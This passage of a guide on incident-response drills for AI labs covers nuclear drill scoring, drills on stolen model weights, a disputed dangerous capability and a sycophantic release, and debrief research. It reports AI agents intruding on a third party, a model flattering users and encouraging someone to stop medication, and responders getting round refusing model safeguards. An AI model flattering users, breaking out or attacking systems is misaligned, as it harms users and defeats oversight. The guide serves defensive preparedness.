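| 22:52 | A colleague spots the traffic, the engineer revokes the second key, and the copying stops | Everyone correctly thinks the copying has stopped |

If the lab records only that the team stopped the theft, this drill looks like a success. The total time of 52 minutes is more useful, but it doesn't show what to fix. The longest delay was the 18 minutes when the two people in charge believed they had already succeeded, and a faster alert wouldn't have shortened it. The lab needs a way to check that revoking an account has worked.

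Something similar happened when Google simulated a long power cut at a data center. The staff needed to buy a large amount of diesel without their usual approvers, and nobody knew where to find the emergency spending procedure. An employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card. An observer who recorded only whether the staff found a way to pay would have missed that they couldn't find the procedure.

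Speed is a poor measure of a decision, because a team can be fast and wrong. Before the drill, the planner should write down which decisions would be acceptable at each point, given the information the team will have. A decision the planner didn't expect may still be sensible, so the observer should judge it against the plan and the evidence the participant had, and write down the reason. Setting the criteria in advance makes it harder to excuse a friend's mistake, or to condemn a reasonable decision because the scenario turned out badly.

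### How US nuclear plants score drills

The US nuclear industry has a numerical score for much of this, which the NRC uses to decide whether a plant's emergency preparedness needs extra attention. NEI (2013), a guideline from the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, sets out the detailed rules. A newer edition replaced it in January 2025, according to the NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance*, but the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) gives the same formula and thresholds as the 2013 edition.

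The score is the percentage of "opportunities" that staff handled both on time and accurately over the past eight quarters, in drills, exercises and real events. There are four types of opportunity:

- classifying the emergency, or raising its classification
- notifying state or local authorities of that classification
- working out a recommendation to protect the public, such as evacuation
- notifying the authorities of that recommendation

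A drill that reaches the most serious class, a general emergency, therefore contains four opportunities at that stage alone.

In a nuclear plant drill, staff have 15 minutes each for the classification, the recommendation and the notification. The clock for a classification starts when the instruments show that the plant has crossed an emergency threshold, even if nobody has noticed. To be accurate, the classification and the recommendation must fit the plan, and the notification form must contain facts such as the type of emergency, the wind direction and whether the plant is releasing radiation. A form that doesn't say whether the event is a drill counts as a failure. Declaring an emergency when the plant hasn't crossed a threshold also counts as a failure. This matters because penalizing only slow reactions would encourage false alarms.

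The plant must choose the scored opportunities beforehand and can't remove one because it went badly. A correct action counts as a failure if it follows a controller's prompt.

Suppose a drill starts with a lesser emergency, which gives two opportunities, and grows into a general emergency, which gives four more. The crew handles everything correctly except that it takes 19 minutes to pass on the evacuation advice. It scores 5 out of 6, or 83%. The plant adds these to its running totals. In NEI's own sample data, a plant has 75 successes in 84 opportunities over eight quarters:

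75 / 84 × 100 = 89.3%

A plant at or above 90% is "green": it handles its own corrections and receives routine inspections. Below 90% it is "white" and can expect more oversight, and below 70% it is "yellow." The sample plant is white, although it succeeded at all 12 opportunities in the latest quarter. One more success in the past two years would have made it green.

The 90% threshold rests on the judgment of a group of experts who thought it demanding but achievable, not on sound statistics. NRC staff estimated from inspection reports that plants had failed 51 of 1,410 opportunities, a success rate of about 96%. They counted an opportunity as a success if the inspector hadn't reported a problem. They then took the square root of the success rate, called the result (9.7 points) a standard deviation, subtracted it from the success rate and rounded up to 90%. The NRC admits that this may not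 be rigorous, and it isn't, because the square root of a percentage doesn't measure how much performance varies between plants.

A plant could also reach 90% by training one excellent crew and using it every time. The NRC foresaw this and worried about crews going through "dress rehearsals" before the scored drill, so it added a participation indicator, which is the percentage of people in key emergency positions who have taken part in a drill or real event in the past eight quarters. The threshold for green is 80%. In NEI's sample data, 53 of 64 have taken part, or 83%. Someone with two key positions counts twice and needs suitable practice for both. Coaches and controllers also get credit, which seems generous because explaining a job is different from doing it under pressure.

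The NRC tested the drill score against data from 70 plants and found that it generally identified those whose emergency preparedness was already getting worse. This suggests the score reflects real differences in preparedness, though the NRC compared it with its own view of the plants, not with their performance in actual emergencies.

Another weakness of the method is that a plant can raise a falling score by holding more drills, which dilute its failures. The NRC regards this as a strength, and it is fine if the extra drills are hard. NEI's draft *Proposed Performance Objectives and Associated Metrics for a Performance-Based EP Program* (2023) instead counts the objectives a plant missed over eight quarters, rating it green for at most one and yellow for two or more. Easy drills can't dilute that count, but every additional drill is another chance to miss an objective, so managers might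 hold fewer to protect the plant's rating.

### Measures for an AI lab

A lab can borrow the structure of the nuclear indicators. Classifying a reactor emergency resembles deciding how serious an AI incident is, and both organizations have to tell outsiders quickly. The closest equivalent of a recommendation to evacuate is containment, such as cutting off an account or restricting a model. These measures would cover the main parts of a response:

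| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Recognition time | Minutes from the first evidence on a system that staff monitor until someone reports a possible incident |
| Decision time | Minutes from the same evidence until someone with authority sets the correct severity level |
| Containment time | Minutes from the same evidence until a check confirms that the harm has stopped |
| Loss | The harm before containment, such as the share of the dummy weight file that left the network |
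| Notification | Required notices that reached the right person on time with the right facts, as a share of all required notices |
| Unaided success | Scored acts that people performed correctly, on time and without a prompt, as a share of all the acts chosen beforehand |
| Coverage | Share of people on the emergency duty roster who have performed their own role in a drill in the past year, with a separate figure for nights and weekends |

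In the invented drill above, recognition took 16 minutes, the decision took 31 and containment took 52, all measured from 22:00. If the lab measured recognition from when the engineer opened the alert, it would leave out the nine minutes in which nobody looked.

The lab has to set its own time limits, because the 15-minute goal comes from nuclear reactors. For theft of model weights, a useful limit is how long a thief would need to copy the weights over the lab's network. If copying takes 40 minutes and the team takes 52 to contain the theft, the drill is a failure, however well the team worked together.

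Drills about a dangerous capability fit the table less well, because the evidence may build up over days with no clear starting point. Observers can still score whether the test results reached the person with authority, whether that person heard the main objection, and whether anyone recorded the decision and the reasons for it. In some of these drills, the evidence should turn out to have an innocent explanation, or staff will learn that the right answer is always to stop.

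A lab shouldn't copy the 90% threshold. The NRC expected a typical plant to have about 60 opportunities a year, but a lab that holds two drills a year with eight scored acts in each has only 16. Even if its staff had a 90% chance of getting each act right, independently of the others, the lab would score below 90% in almost half of all years. With so few acts, it is better to report "13 of 16" and list the three failures than to report a score of 81%.

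### Scores that make people hide trouble

Any score can give people a reason to hide problems. If bonuses depend on containment time, managers will prefer easy scenarios, warn their staff before drills and argue about when timing should have started. The lab's scores will then improve, but it will know less about its weaknesses.

The NRC partly avoids this by treating a mistake differently from a failure to notice one. Under its procedure for resident inspectors, NRC (2026), poor performance in a drill is not necessarily a regulatory issue if the plant records the problem and corrects it. If the plant's review misses a weakness that the inspector saw, the inspector must assess how serious the omission is. During inspected exercises, inspectors withhold their observations until the plant has finished its review, so the staff can't simply repeat them.

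A lab could have two observers write down every problem they see during a drill and keep their lists private until the participants have held their debrief. The lab could then count how many of those problems the participants raised themselves. If the observers saw ten and the participants raised four, the lab can't yet rely on its teams to report their own faults. A team that performed badly but raised nine of the ten would be in a better position to improve.

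Managers can still spoil this measure by punishing people who speak up. According to *Weathering the Unexpected*, the focus after a failure must be on fixing the error, not reprimanding a person or team. A lab can help convince staff of this by keeping drill results out of performance reviews and publishing an executive's mistakes first.

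## Three worked drills: stolen weights, a dangerous capability, a harmful release

The stories, clock times, costs and pass limits in these three drills are fictional, so a lab should substitute figures from its own systems. Real incidents supply details that a planner would struggle to make up, such as how long an insider can go unnoticed and what a company does when its tests give no clear answer.

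Controllers should deliver each inject at its stated time, even if the team is still arguing about the previous one, because news in a real incident rarely arrives when people are ready for it.

### Stolen weights

A theft at Google involved chip designs and software rather than weights, but it shows how slowly a company can notice theft by an insider. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of secrets to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded them to a personal computer. Google's systems already logged employees' transfers to file-sharing services, according to the Justice Department's original indictment. Yet The Wire China reports that security staff received a tip about Ding only on December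 29, and then found hundreds of uploads in the logs from Ding's work laptop.

About 19 months passed between the first copying and the tip, though the theft took no great skill. The judge described it as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A drill should therefore test whether anyone searches old logs, as well as whether anyone reacts to a new alert.

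Weights are the finished model, so a thief doesn't have to build one, as they would from stolen documents. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND examined how to protect weights from attackers of different strengths. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct routes of attack in its summary of the same name. One drill can't cover them all, so this one leaves the route unexplained. Responders face much the same decisions whichever route the thief took.

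The suspect is a researcher with legitimate access, whom a lab's defenses may not stop. The security standard in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) covered criminal groups and many insiders, but not insiders who already had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. A lab therefore depends more heavily on noticing and responding to what such a person does.

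The objective is for staff to stop an unexplained transfer, preserve the evidence and call the government without first deciding whether a colleague is guilty. The participants are the on-call security engineer, an infrastructure engineer, the incident commander, the head of research, a lawyer, someone from human resources, and the executive who can halt training. Controllers play the researcher and a government official. The Friday night part of the drill is live and uses a dummy file, and the Saturday morning part is a tabletop exercise.

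| Time | Inject | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fri 21:40 | An alert shows unusual traffic leaving the storage system that holds the weights. A backup often runs on Friday nights. | Open an incident, or wait to see whether the backup finishes? |
| 21:50 | The traffic is using the access of a researcher who resigned on Monday. A colleague approved that access, and the colleague is in tonight's response channel. | Who may know about the suspicion, and does the colleague stay in the channel? |
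| 22:00 | Revoking the researcher's access may not stop the traffic. Closing every outbound connection would, but it might interrupt a large training run. | Who can halt research, and do they do it? |
| 22:20 | An engineer offers to wipe and rebuild the affected machines immediately. | Save the evidence first, or remove any intruder first? |
| 22:45 | The researcher calls back from a wedding and reports having lost a laptop the day before. | Who speaks to the researcher, and does the story change anything? |
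| 23:15 | Older logs show that the same access sent out a complete copy of another model six weeks ago. | Whom does the lab call tonight? |
| Sat 10:00 | The government official asks what the stolen model can do without its safeguards. | What can the lab still do to limit the harm? |

The 23:15 inject guarantees that a copy is gone, however fast the team was. Without it, a quick team would never practice the aftermath.

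The 22:00 decision is probably the most expensive of the night. Suppose that closing the connections interrupts training for three hours at a cost of $600,000, and that losing the weights would cost $1 billion. If closing them would save the weights, it is worth doing whenever the probability of theft, *p*, satisfies:

*p* × $1,000,000,000 > $600,000

Closing the connections is therefore worthwhile at any probability of theft above 0.06%, so an engineer who sees even a one-in-twenty chance should close them. The calculation somewhat overstates the case for closing them, because the weights may already be gone and because staff will soon ignore the alert if the lab halts research every week. Still, the on-call engineer needs advance permission to act, because someone who fears being blamed for wasting $600,000 will probably wait for more evidence.

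The time available depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection:

copying time = file size / transfer rate

A two-terabyte file takes about 33 minutes to copy at one gigabyte per second and about 11 hours at 50 megabytes per second. A team that needs 45 minutes to act loses the whole file at the higher speed and about 7% of it at the lower one. In 2025, Anthropic introduced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, and hoped eventually to lower them enough to make it very difficult to copy a model before anyone noticed. A lab without such limits may discover in this drill that people can't respond fast enough and that software must close the connection.

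At Anthropic, anyone who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. If weights are stolen from a lab with a similar rule, the approver may be an accomplice, someone the thief deceived, or just a witness. The incident commander can truthfully say that anyone connected with the access request has to leave the channel, which avoids accusing anyone.

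Staff should disconnect the affected machines, then copy their logs and memory, and only then rebuild them. They should also record what they saw separately from what they think it means. A jury convicted Ding of both economic espionage and trade secret theft in January 2026. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft verdict stood, and Ding has appealed. An 11-day trial couldn't establish whom Ding meant to help, so responders shouldn't try to settle a thief's intent at 11 p.m. on a Friday.

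Calling the government early gives investigators a chance to act while the evidence is fresh. But an agency might ask the lab to leave the suspect's access open so that investigators can watch, just when the lab wants to cut it off. The controller playing the official should make that request in at least one run of the drill. The lab also needs its own rule for when to call, because the law may not settle this. California's reporting duty covers a weight theft only if someone is hurt.

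By Saturday the lab can't recover the copy. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, that whoever has it can remove the model's safety training. Most of the remaining work is to protect other people. The lab can give the government its test results for the model without safeguards, warn the organizations most at risk, tell other labs what it knows about the theft, and look for signs that someone is using the copy. It should also check whether the thief took research secrets. Thiergart noted that these may amount to a few lines of code, so a limit on data volume won't prevent their theft. If the next model's weights are in the same storage system, somebody has to decide whether training can continue there.

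The team passes if:

- someone opens an incident by 21:55
- the colleague who approved the access has left the channel by 22:00
- a person with authority decides about the outbound connections by 22:15, and someone checks by 22:30 that the traffic has stopped
- staff save the logs and memory before anyone rebuilds a machine
- someone starts searching at least a year of older logs by 22:45, without a hint from a controller
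- the lab reaches a named government contact within an hour of learning that a full copy has left
- by noon on Saturday, the lab has a one-page list of the stolen model's dangerous capabilities and the people it will warn

The drill is likely to show that nobody on call can close the outbound connections, or that nobody knows whether doing so would stop training. The logs may go back only 90 days. Human resources may have no weekend phone number, and the government contact in the plan may have changed jobs.

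### A dangerous capability

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide how to release Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule this capability out, so it released the model with the stronger protections that its policy required for models with that capability, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It said that it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

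A lab that asks whether it can rule out a dangerous capability may decide differently from one that asks whether the model has crossed the limit. Suppose the limit is 60 correct answers on a test of 100 tasks, and a new model gets 58. That is below the limit, but a model whose true success rate was exactly 60% would score 58 or lower about 38% of the time, if the tasks are independent. The lab therefore hasn't established whether the model is dangerous or safe.

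Anthropic could be cautious because it had prepared. After launching the previous model, it decided to have the stronger protections ready for the next one whether or not tests showed they were needed. If a lab waits for a clear result before building safeguards, it will have to either launch without them or delay when it reaches the last week.

The precaution offers limited reassurance because Anthropic still released the model, so the decision's value depended on how well the safeguards worked. Testing had revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which the company says it found ways to fix. Anthropic also released Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved less on the relevant tests, under the earlier protections instead of ASL-3.

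A test can also produce dangerous findings, even if the lab never releases the model. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

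Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gave details of attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, whereas the December findings concern cryptography in use. The contrast suggests that a lab could reasonably start by asking whether publication would expose anyone who hasn't yet had time to protect themselves.

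The public heard about the December findings in stages. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some current cryptographic systems. The same day, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies supported the government's call to switch to newer standards, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention their part in the discovery. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that a day later Britain's cybersecurity agency had to explain that the threat was unrelated to other cryptographic research Anthropic had published that week. The British had learned of the discovery from their US partner through classified channels. A lab that tells one government should ask who will tell the others.

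The companies' account is useful as a list of things to do, but not for setting a time limit. Without the discovery dates, outsiders can't judge what "promptly" meant.

The goal of this drill is for the lab to make a clear decision on disputed evidence before a launch goes ahead by default. It is a four-hour tabletop exercise covering the last nine days before the launch. The participants are the head of testing, a tester, two cryptographers, the executives who control release and training, the head of product, the security lead, a spokesperson and a lawyer. Each cryptographer gets a private brief with good reasons for a different conclusion, so neither has to fake the disagreement.

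| Days to launch | Inject | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 9, morning | The model solves 58 of 100 tasks in a test of finding weaknesses in encryption. The lab's limit is 60, and the previous model solved 31. | Does the lab treat the model as over the limit, and who must know today? |
| 9, afternoon | One answer looks like a real weakness in an encryption method that banks use. The tester has posted it in a chat channel with 400 members. | Who may see it, and does testing continue? |
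| 7 | One cryptographer thinks the answer restates a known result. The other thinks it is new and wants two weeks to check. | What evidence would settle this, and who decides without it? |
| 6 | The head of product proposes launching on time with a filter for cryptography questions. The engineers building the filter need three more weeks. | Launch, launch with restrictions, or delay? |
| 5 | Researchers want to keep using the model internally to help train its successor. | Does a hold on release also cover internal use and training? |
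| 3 | A journalist has heard about a delay and links it to an unrelated encryption paper that the lab published this week. | What can the spokesperson truthfully say, and does the government already know? |
| 2 | A controller opens a sealed envelope with the result of the check. | Does the decision stand, and what will the lab publish? |

Before the drill, a controller tosses a coin to decide whether the envelope contains a confirmed weakness or a harmless explanation. The observers should finish scoring the launch decision before anyone opens the envelope.

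The planner can make the experts' disagreement easier or harder to resolve through the choice of finding. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that some results are easy to check. For example, anyone could test the full attack on HAWK by running the code on a weaker version and seeing whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was a subtler gain in speed. A machine-checked proof can help with results like that, but experts may still have to check that the formal theorem matches the intended claim. This drill should use a finding that can't be settled quickly by running a program.

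A "pause" involves three separate decisions, about release, internal use and training, but participants often treat it as one. Delaying a release does little to contain a finding that 400 employees can read, and it does not stop a model that is already helping to build its successor. Continued internal use can be reasonable, since the lab may need the model to confirm the weakness or work on a defense. The lab could limit that work to a small group and stop everything else.

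The hardest question for the lawyer is whether to tell the government while the experts still disagree. A false alarm wastes officials' time and may make them slower to respond to the next warning. But if the lab waits two weeks for certainty, defenders could lose that time. I think the lab should call early and explain the disagreement, including what each expert believes and how confident each is.

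These are the pass criteria:

- The executive who can delay the launch hears the score within four hours, along with its margin of error.
- Security staff restrict access to the possible weakness within 30 minutes of the chat post and list everyone who has seen it.
- At least five days before launch, a named person decides about release, internal use and training separately, and sets a date to review each decision.
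- The written record includes the strongest objection, in words that the person who raised it accepts.
- A government contact hears about the possible weakness within 24 hours of an expert calling it plausibly new.
- The spokesperson says nothing false and confirms nothing that would help an attacker.

The most likely gap is unclear authority, especially over internal use. The lab may also find that its threshold has no margin of error, that its safeguards cover biology but not cryptography, or that the one employee who could check the finding isn't allowed to see it. Summaries may also drop uncertainty, so that "we can't rule it out" has become "the model is under the limit" by the time a dispute reaches the chief executive.

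### A harmful release

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 looked successful by several of the company's own measures. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Staff watched the early signs over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model was flattering users, endorsing their doubts and encouraging impulsive acts. Late Sunday night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

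Before the launch, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. It released the update because users seemed to like it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

The A/B tests may have missed the model's sycophancy because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update also used as a new training signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that adding this signal, along with other changes, had weakened the one that kept sycophancy in check. If people reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well in a test based partly on their ratings.

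Averages can also hide rare but serious harm. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. An update that seriously harmed one user in 10,000 would harm 50,000 people a week. An A/B test with 20,000 users would include about two of them, and their ratings would barely change the average. After the release, users reported that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes.

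OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgment. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, consider an extra trial phase with volunteers, and announce even subtle updates. The software developer Simon Willison found the company's first explanation thin but compared the longer one to a good report on a service outage (Willison (2025)). In the longer one, OpenAI was unusually frank about its mistake, but it didn't say who overruled the testers or when the first serious complaint arrived. A lab would need both facts to improve its own response.

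In this drill, staff practice acting on a credible report of harm while the overall numbers still look good. The scenario is that an update released on Friday makes a model more agreeable. The participants are the on-call product engineer, the incident commander, a tester, the head of safety, the head of product, a customer manager, a security analyst and a spokesperson. Staff roll back the update on a replica of the service, so real customers are not affected.

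| Saturday | Inject | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Thumbs-up ratings have risen by four points since the update. Forty users complain that the model praises obviously bad plans. | Open an incident? |
| 10:30 | A tester finds a note written before the launch, saying that the model "felt wrong." The launch team had set it aside. | Does the note change how serious this is? |
| 11:15 | A woman sends a transcript in which the model encourages her brother to stop taking his medication. | Change the system prompt, restrict the model, roll it back, or wait? |
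| 12:00 | A new system prompt halves the flattery in short tests but does little in long conversations. | Is that enough to cancel the rollback? |
| 12:45 | A large business customer has built a service on a feature that the older version lacks. A rollback will shut the service down. | Does the customer get an exemption or more time? |
| 13:30 | Another customer reports that an intruder used the updated model during an attack. The lab's AI tool refuses to analyze the attack logs. | How does the investigation continue, and where may the logs go? |
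| 15:00 | Errors rise when the rollback is 60% complete. A journalist asks whether the model is safe to use. | Continue, slow down or stop, and what does the lab tell the public? |

OpenAI's quick partial fix followed by a full rollback is a good pattern to practice. It reduces harm early, and if one measure fails, the lab still has the other. But a team can easily mistake the partial fix for a solution. In this drill, the partial fix works best in short conversations, which are the easiest to test, so someone has to ask how well it works in long ones.

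A rollback is a change to a huge running service. OpenAI said its rollback took about 24 hours, partly to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. That is twice the 12 hours in the Future of Life Institute's later survey question about rollbacks, so still having the older version doesn't guarantee that a lab can meet that limit. At the 15:00 inject, the team must choose between a slower rollback and a broken service.

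The business customer has a fair complaint, since it built its service on something the lab sold. The lab should base any exemption on how the customer uses the model, not on the size of the contract. A temporary exemption may be sensible for a service that sorts invoices, where flattery probably does little harm, but an exemption for one that gives medical advice would leave the flattery in place where it is most dangerous. Each exemption also adds a version to monitor, so it needs an expiry date.

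The refusal at 13:30 is based on a real incident. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was investigating an intrusion by what turned out to be OpenAI's agents. Its staff first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that this meant submitting many real attack commands, and that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (its weights can be downloaded by anyone), and ran it on its own machines. Staff then worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and the attack data never left the company.

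Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model they can run themselves chosen and checked before an incident. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, security chief Diana Kelley noted that no leading provider offered legitimate responders a verified way around AI models' refusals. *AI models broke out and attacked a third party*, law-firm advice from Bloch, recommends that incident plans allow for AI tools failing.

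A frontier lab has an advantage over Hugging Face because it controls its own models and may have versions with fewer restrictions, but it still needs someone on duty who can authorize their use. Restrictions may also become a bigger problem, since Anthropic and OpenAI said in their December statement that they were strengthening safeguards on internal as well as commercial models, to keep them from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. In this drill, if the lab's analysis tool runs on the updated model, responders are also relying on a model that tends to agree with them. They should use an older version, or check a sample of the updated model's conclusions by hand.

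To pass, the team must meet these limits:

| Task | Limit |
|---|---|
| Open an incident | 10:30 |
| Choose a first measure after the medication report | 11:45 |
| Put that measure into effect and test it in both short and long conversations | 12:30 |
| Decide on a full rollback | 12:30 |
| Warn affected business customers | 30 minutes before their service changes |
| Resume the log analysis with another approved tool, or by hand | 14:30 |
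| Publish a statement on what has changed and what users should do | 16:00 |
| Complete the rollback and confirm that the behavior has gone | Midnight |

The rollback will take longer than the staff's Saturday session, so a smaller crew should finish it on the replica that evening. If the drill ended once everyone agreed to roll back, it wouldn't test the rollback itself, which is the part most likely to fail.

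This drill will often reveal that complaints reach a support team that can't open an incident, and that testers' doubts never reach the people on call. The lab may have no list of customers who depend on the new version. The backup analysis model may lack permission to read the logs. A subtler gap is the lack of a test for the behavior the lab is trying to remove. Without one, staff can confirm that the old version is running but not that it has solved the problem.

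### What the drills have in common

All three drills start with evidence that has an innocent explanation (an apparent backup, a score just under the limit, a rise in user ratings), so someone has to open an incident before knowing whether there is one. All three also require a person with the authority to stop something valuable, a record that separates facts from guesses, and a message to outsiders before all the facts are known. A lab can practice these skills in whichever drill is easiest to arrange, and it should use the same severity levels and incident commander role each time. No study has shown how far practicing one of these scenarios improves a lab's response to another, so staff who do well in a release drill still need to practice responding to a theft.

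Only the theft drill makes people investigate a colleague and preserve evidence for a court. It is also the only one in which the lab has permanently lost control of a model.

The capability drill is the only one of the three in which experts disagree in good faith for days and the lab may have to contain an idea that several hundred employees have already read. It also tests whether a decision about release extends to internal use and training. A lab that rehearses only attacks and outages will never practice any of this.

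In the release drill, the lab has to change a service while people are relying on it. Staff must weigh harm to some users against disruption for others, and the rollback can cause new problems. Only this drill includes the refusing AI tool, but a lab could move that inject to the theft drill, where responders would also have attack logs to analyze.

The right pace also differs among the three incidents. In a theft, an hour's delay can be enough for the thief to copy all the weights, so the on-call engineer should act without waiting for approval, even if the alarm might be false. With a disputed test result, the lab usually has time to get a second opinion, as long as somebody sets a deadline. A harmful release calls for a quick partial measure, followed by a more careful rollback. A team that has practiced only thefts may learn to always decide as fast as possible, and then wrongly announce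 a dangerous capability because it didn't check the test result.

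## Debriefing the people who took part

People who debrief after a task usually do better at it the next time than people who don't. The evidence is good enough to justify debriefing after every drill, though the gain is smaller than the figures people usually quote, and few of the studies involved anything like a crisis at an AI lab.

### How well debriefs work

The largest analysis, Keiser and Arthur's *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (2021), pooled 61 studies covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found an average improvement of *d* = 0.79. This figure combines several kinds of results. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews*, a research summary for child welfare agencies, lists them as attitudes (such as confidence), knowledge, teamwork processes (such as communication), and task performance.

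Labs care most about performance, and an earlier meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) looked only at performance. It combined 46 samples from 31 studies and found a *d* of 0.67. The effect was similar in studies that compared people who debriefed with people who didn't (0.72) and studies that compared the same people before and after (0.63).

If performance follows a bell curve, a *d* of 0.67 means that the average debriefed team does better than about 75% of teams that don't debrief, and a *d* of 0.79 means that it does better than about 79%. With either value, a randomly chosen debriefed team would do better than a randomly chosen team that didn't debrief about seven times in ten.

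The 2013 result is better known as a "25% improvement," which appears to be the distance from the 50th percentile to the 75th. The other percentages in the 2013 analysis fit the same conversion. The figure doesn't mean that teams become 25% faster or make 25% fewer mistakes, so it is misleading to repeat, as Allen and colleagues do, that good debriefs can make teams 25% more effective. In the earlier example, where teams took 40 minutes on average to cut off a thief, a *d* of 0.67 would save 8 minutes, or 20%. If the teams' times varied half as much, it would save only 4 minutes.

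Even the average effect of 0.67 standard deviations is probably too high an estimate for a lab that measures drill performance in minutes. Three studies had effects between 2.8 and 4.7, and without them the average falls to 0.54. Studies that relied on subjective ratings also found larger effects (1.07) than those with objective measures (0.58). A lab should expect an improvement of about half a standard deviation, which is still large given that the average debrief in these studies lasted 18 minutes.

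The two meta-analyses also looked at what makes a debrief more effective:

| Feature | 2013 analysis | 2021 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the team or the individual | Team debriefs had a *d* of 1.20 when researchers measured the team's performance, and 0.41 when they measured individuals' | Consistently helped |
| Objective records, such as video | Little difference (0.66 with, 0.62 without) | Consistently helped |
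| A facilitator | 0.75 with one, 0.25 without, but only two samples had none | Depended on other features; team debriefs did best when the team led itself |
| Structure | 0.69 for high structure, 0.54 for medium and 0.32 for none, but only one sample had none | Helped in the military and made little difference in health care |

Both analyses support matching the debrief to whoever needs to improve. If a drill tests whether security, research and legal staff can contain a theft together, they should debrief together and talk mainly about how they passed work to each other. If one tester misread the margin of error on a score, a private conversation will probably help more than a group debrief.

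The disagreements are harder to interpret because most of these comparisons are between studies. Teams that led their own debriefs may have had easier tasks or more experience than teams with a facilitator. Even a small experiment that assigns similar teams to different kinds of debrief is better evidence on a particular choice.

### What the averages leave out

The 2013 analysis counted a meeting as a debrief only if it met four conditions. Participants had to work things out for themselves, the purpose had to be improvement, not evaluation, the discussion had to be about specific events, and the information had to come from more than one source. A lecture from a manager would not have qualified, and neither would many real debriefs. According to The Cove's *Optimising feedback*, the Australian Army's Combat Training Centre found that its after-action reviews had become "more like rituals,"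 with weak results and too much instruction.

Most of the studies also took place in training. Only six of the 46 samples in the 2013 analysis involved real work, and for those six *d* was 0.56. One of the larger workplace studies, by Miriam Erez and co-authors, covered 250 surgical teams. Teams whose members had more regular experience of guided reviews finished operations faster and had fewer adverse events in some kinds of operation. These results are encouraging, but hospitals that review their work carefully may also be better run in other ways.

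In studies of debriefing, participants usually repeated a similar task soon afterwards, often within minutes. *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance* (Muñoz, Cortéz et al., 2022), one of the few studies with a long delay, found no benefit in students retested about 12 weeks after training. An AI lab that holds two drills a year needs the lessons to last longer than that, and to be useful in an emergency that doesn't resemble the drill.

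A more basic problem is that these studies measure only the people who were debriefed. Suppose an on-call engineer learns in a debrief that she can't revoke an account at night but a friend in infrastructure can. In the next drill she calls the friend and saves twenty minutes. A researcher would record a large effect, although the permission is still broken and the next engineer on the roster won't know whom to call.

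### Reviewing what went well

A field experiment in the Israeli army suggests that teams should use debriefs to examine their successes as well as the failures they naturally focus on. In *After-Event Reviews*, Ellis and Davidi (2005) studied 98 soldiers from two companies of an elite unit during a navigation course. Each soldier had to memorize a route and then find about five points along it alone, consulting a map only if necessary. After each exercise, he spent about 15 minutes reviewing it with a commander.

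In one company, commanders asked only about problems, as the unit had always done. In the other, they asked about the decisions behind both failures and successes. Over the following week, scores rose faster in the company that reviewed both.

The researchers also asked ten soldiers from each company to explain one success and one failure. At first, the soldiers gave more causes for their failures than for their successes, but this gap closed during the study. Apparently people can analyze successes as thoroughly as failures when they have to.

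This is a fairly weak experiment. The army wouldn't let the researchers assign soldiers individually, so each method had only one company, and any other difference between the companies could have caused the result. The researchers had performance scores for only 76 soldiers, and the difference in improvement was at the usual boundary for statistical significance (the published figures imply a *p* of about 0.055). The army also refused to allow a group with no reviews, so the experiment can't show how much either method helped overall.

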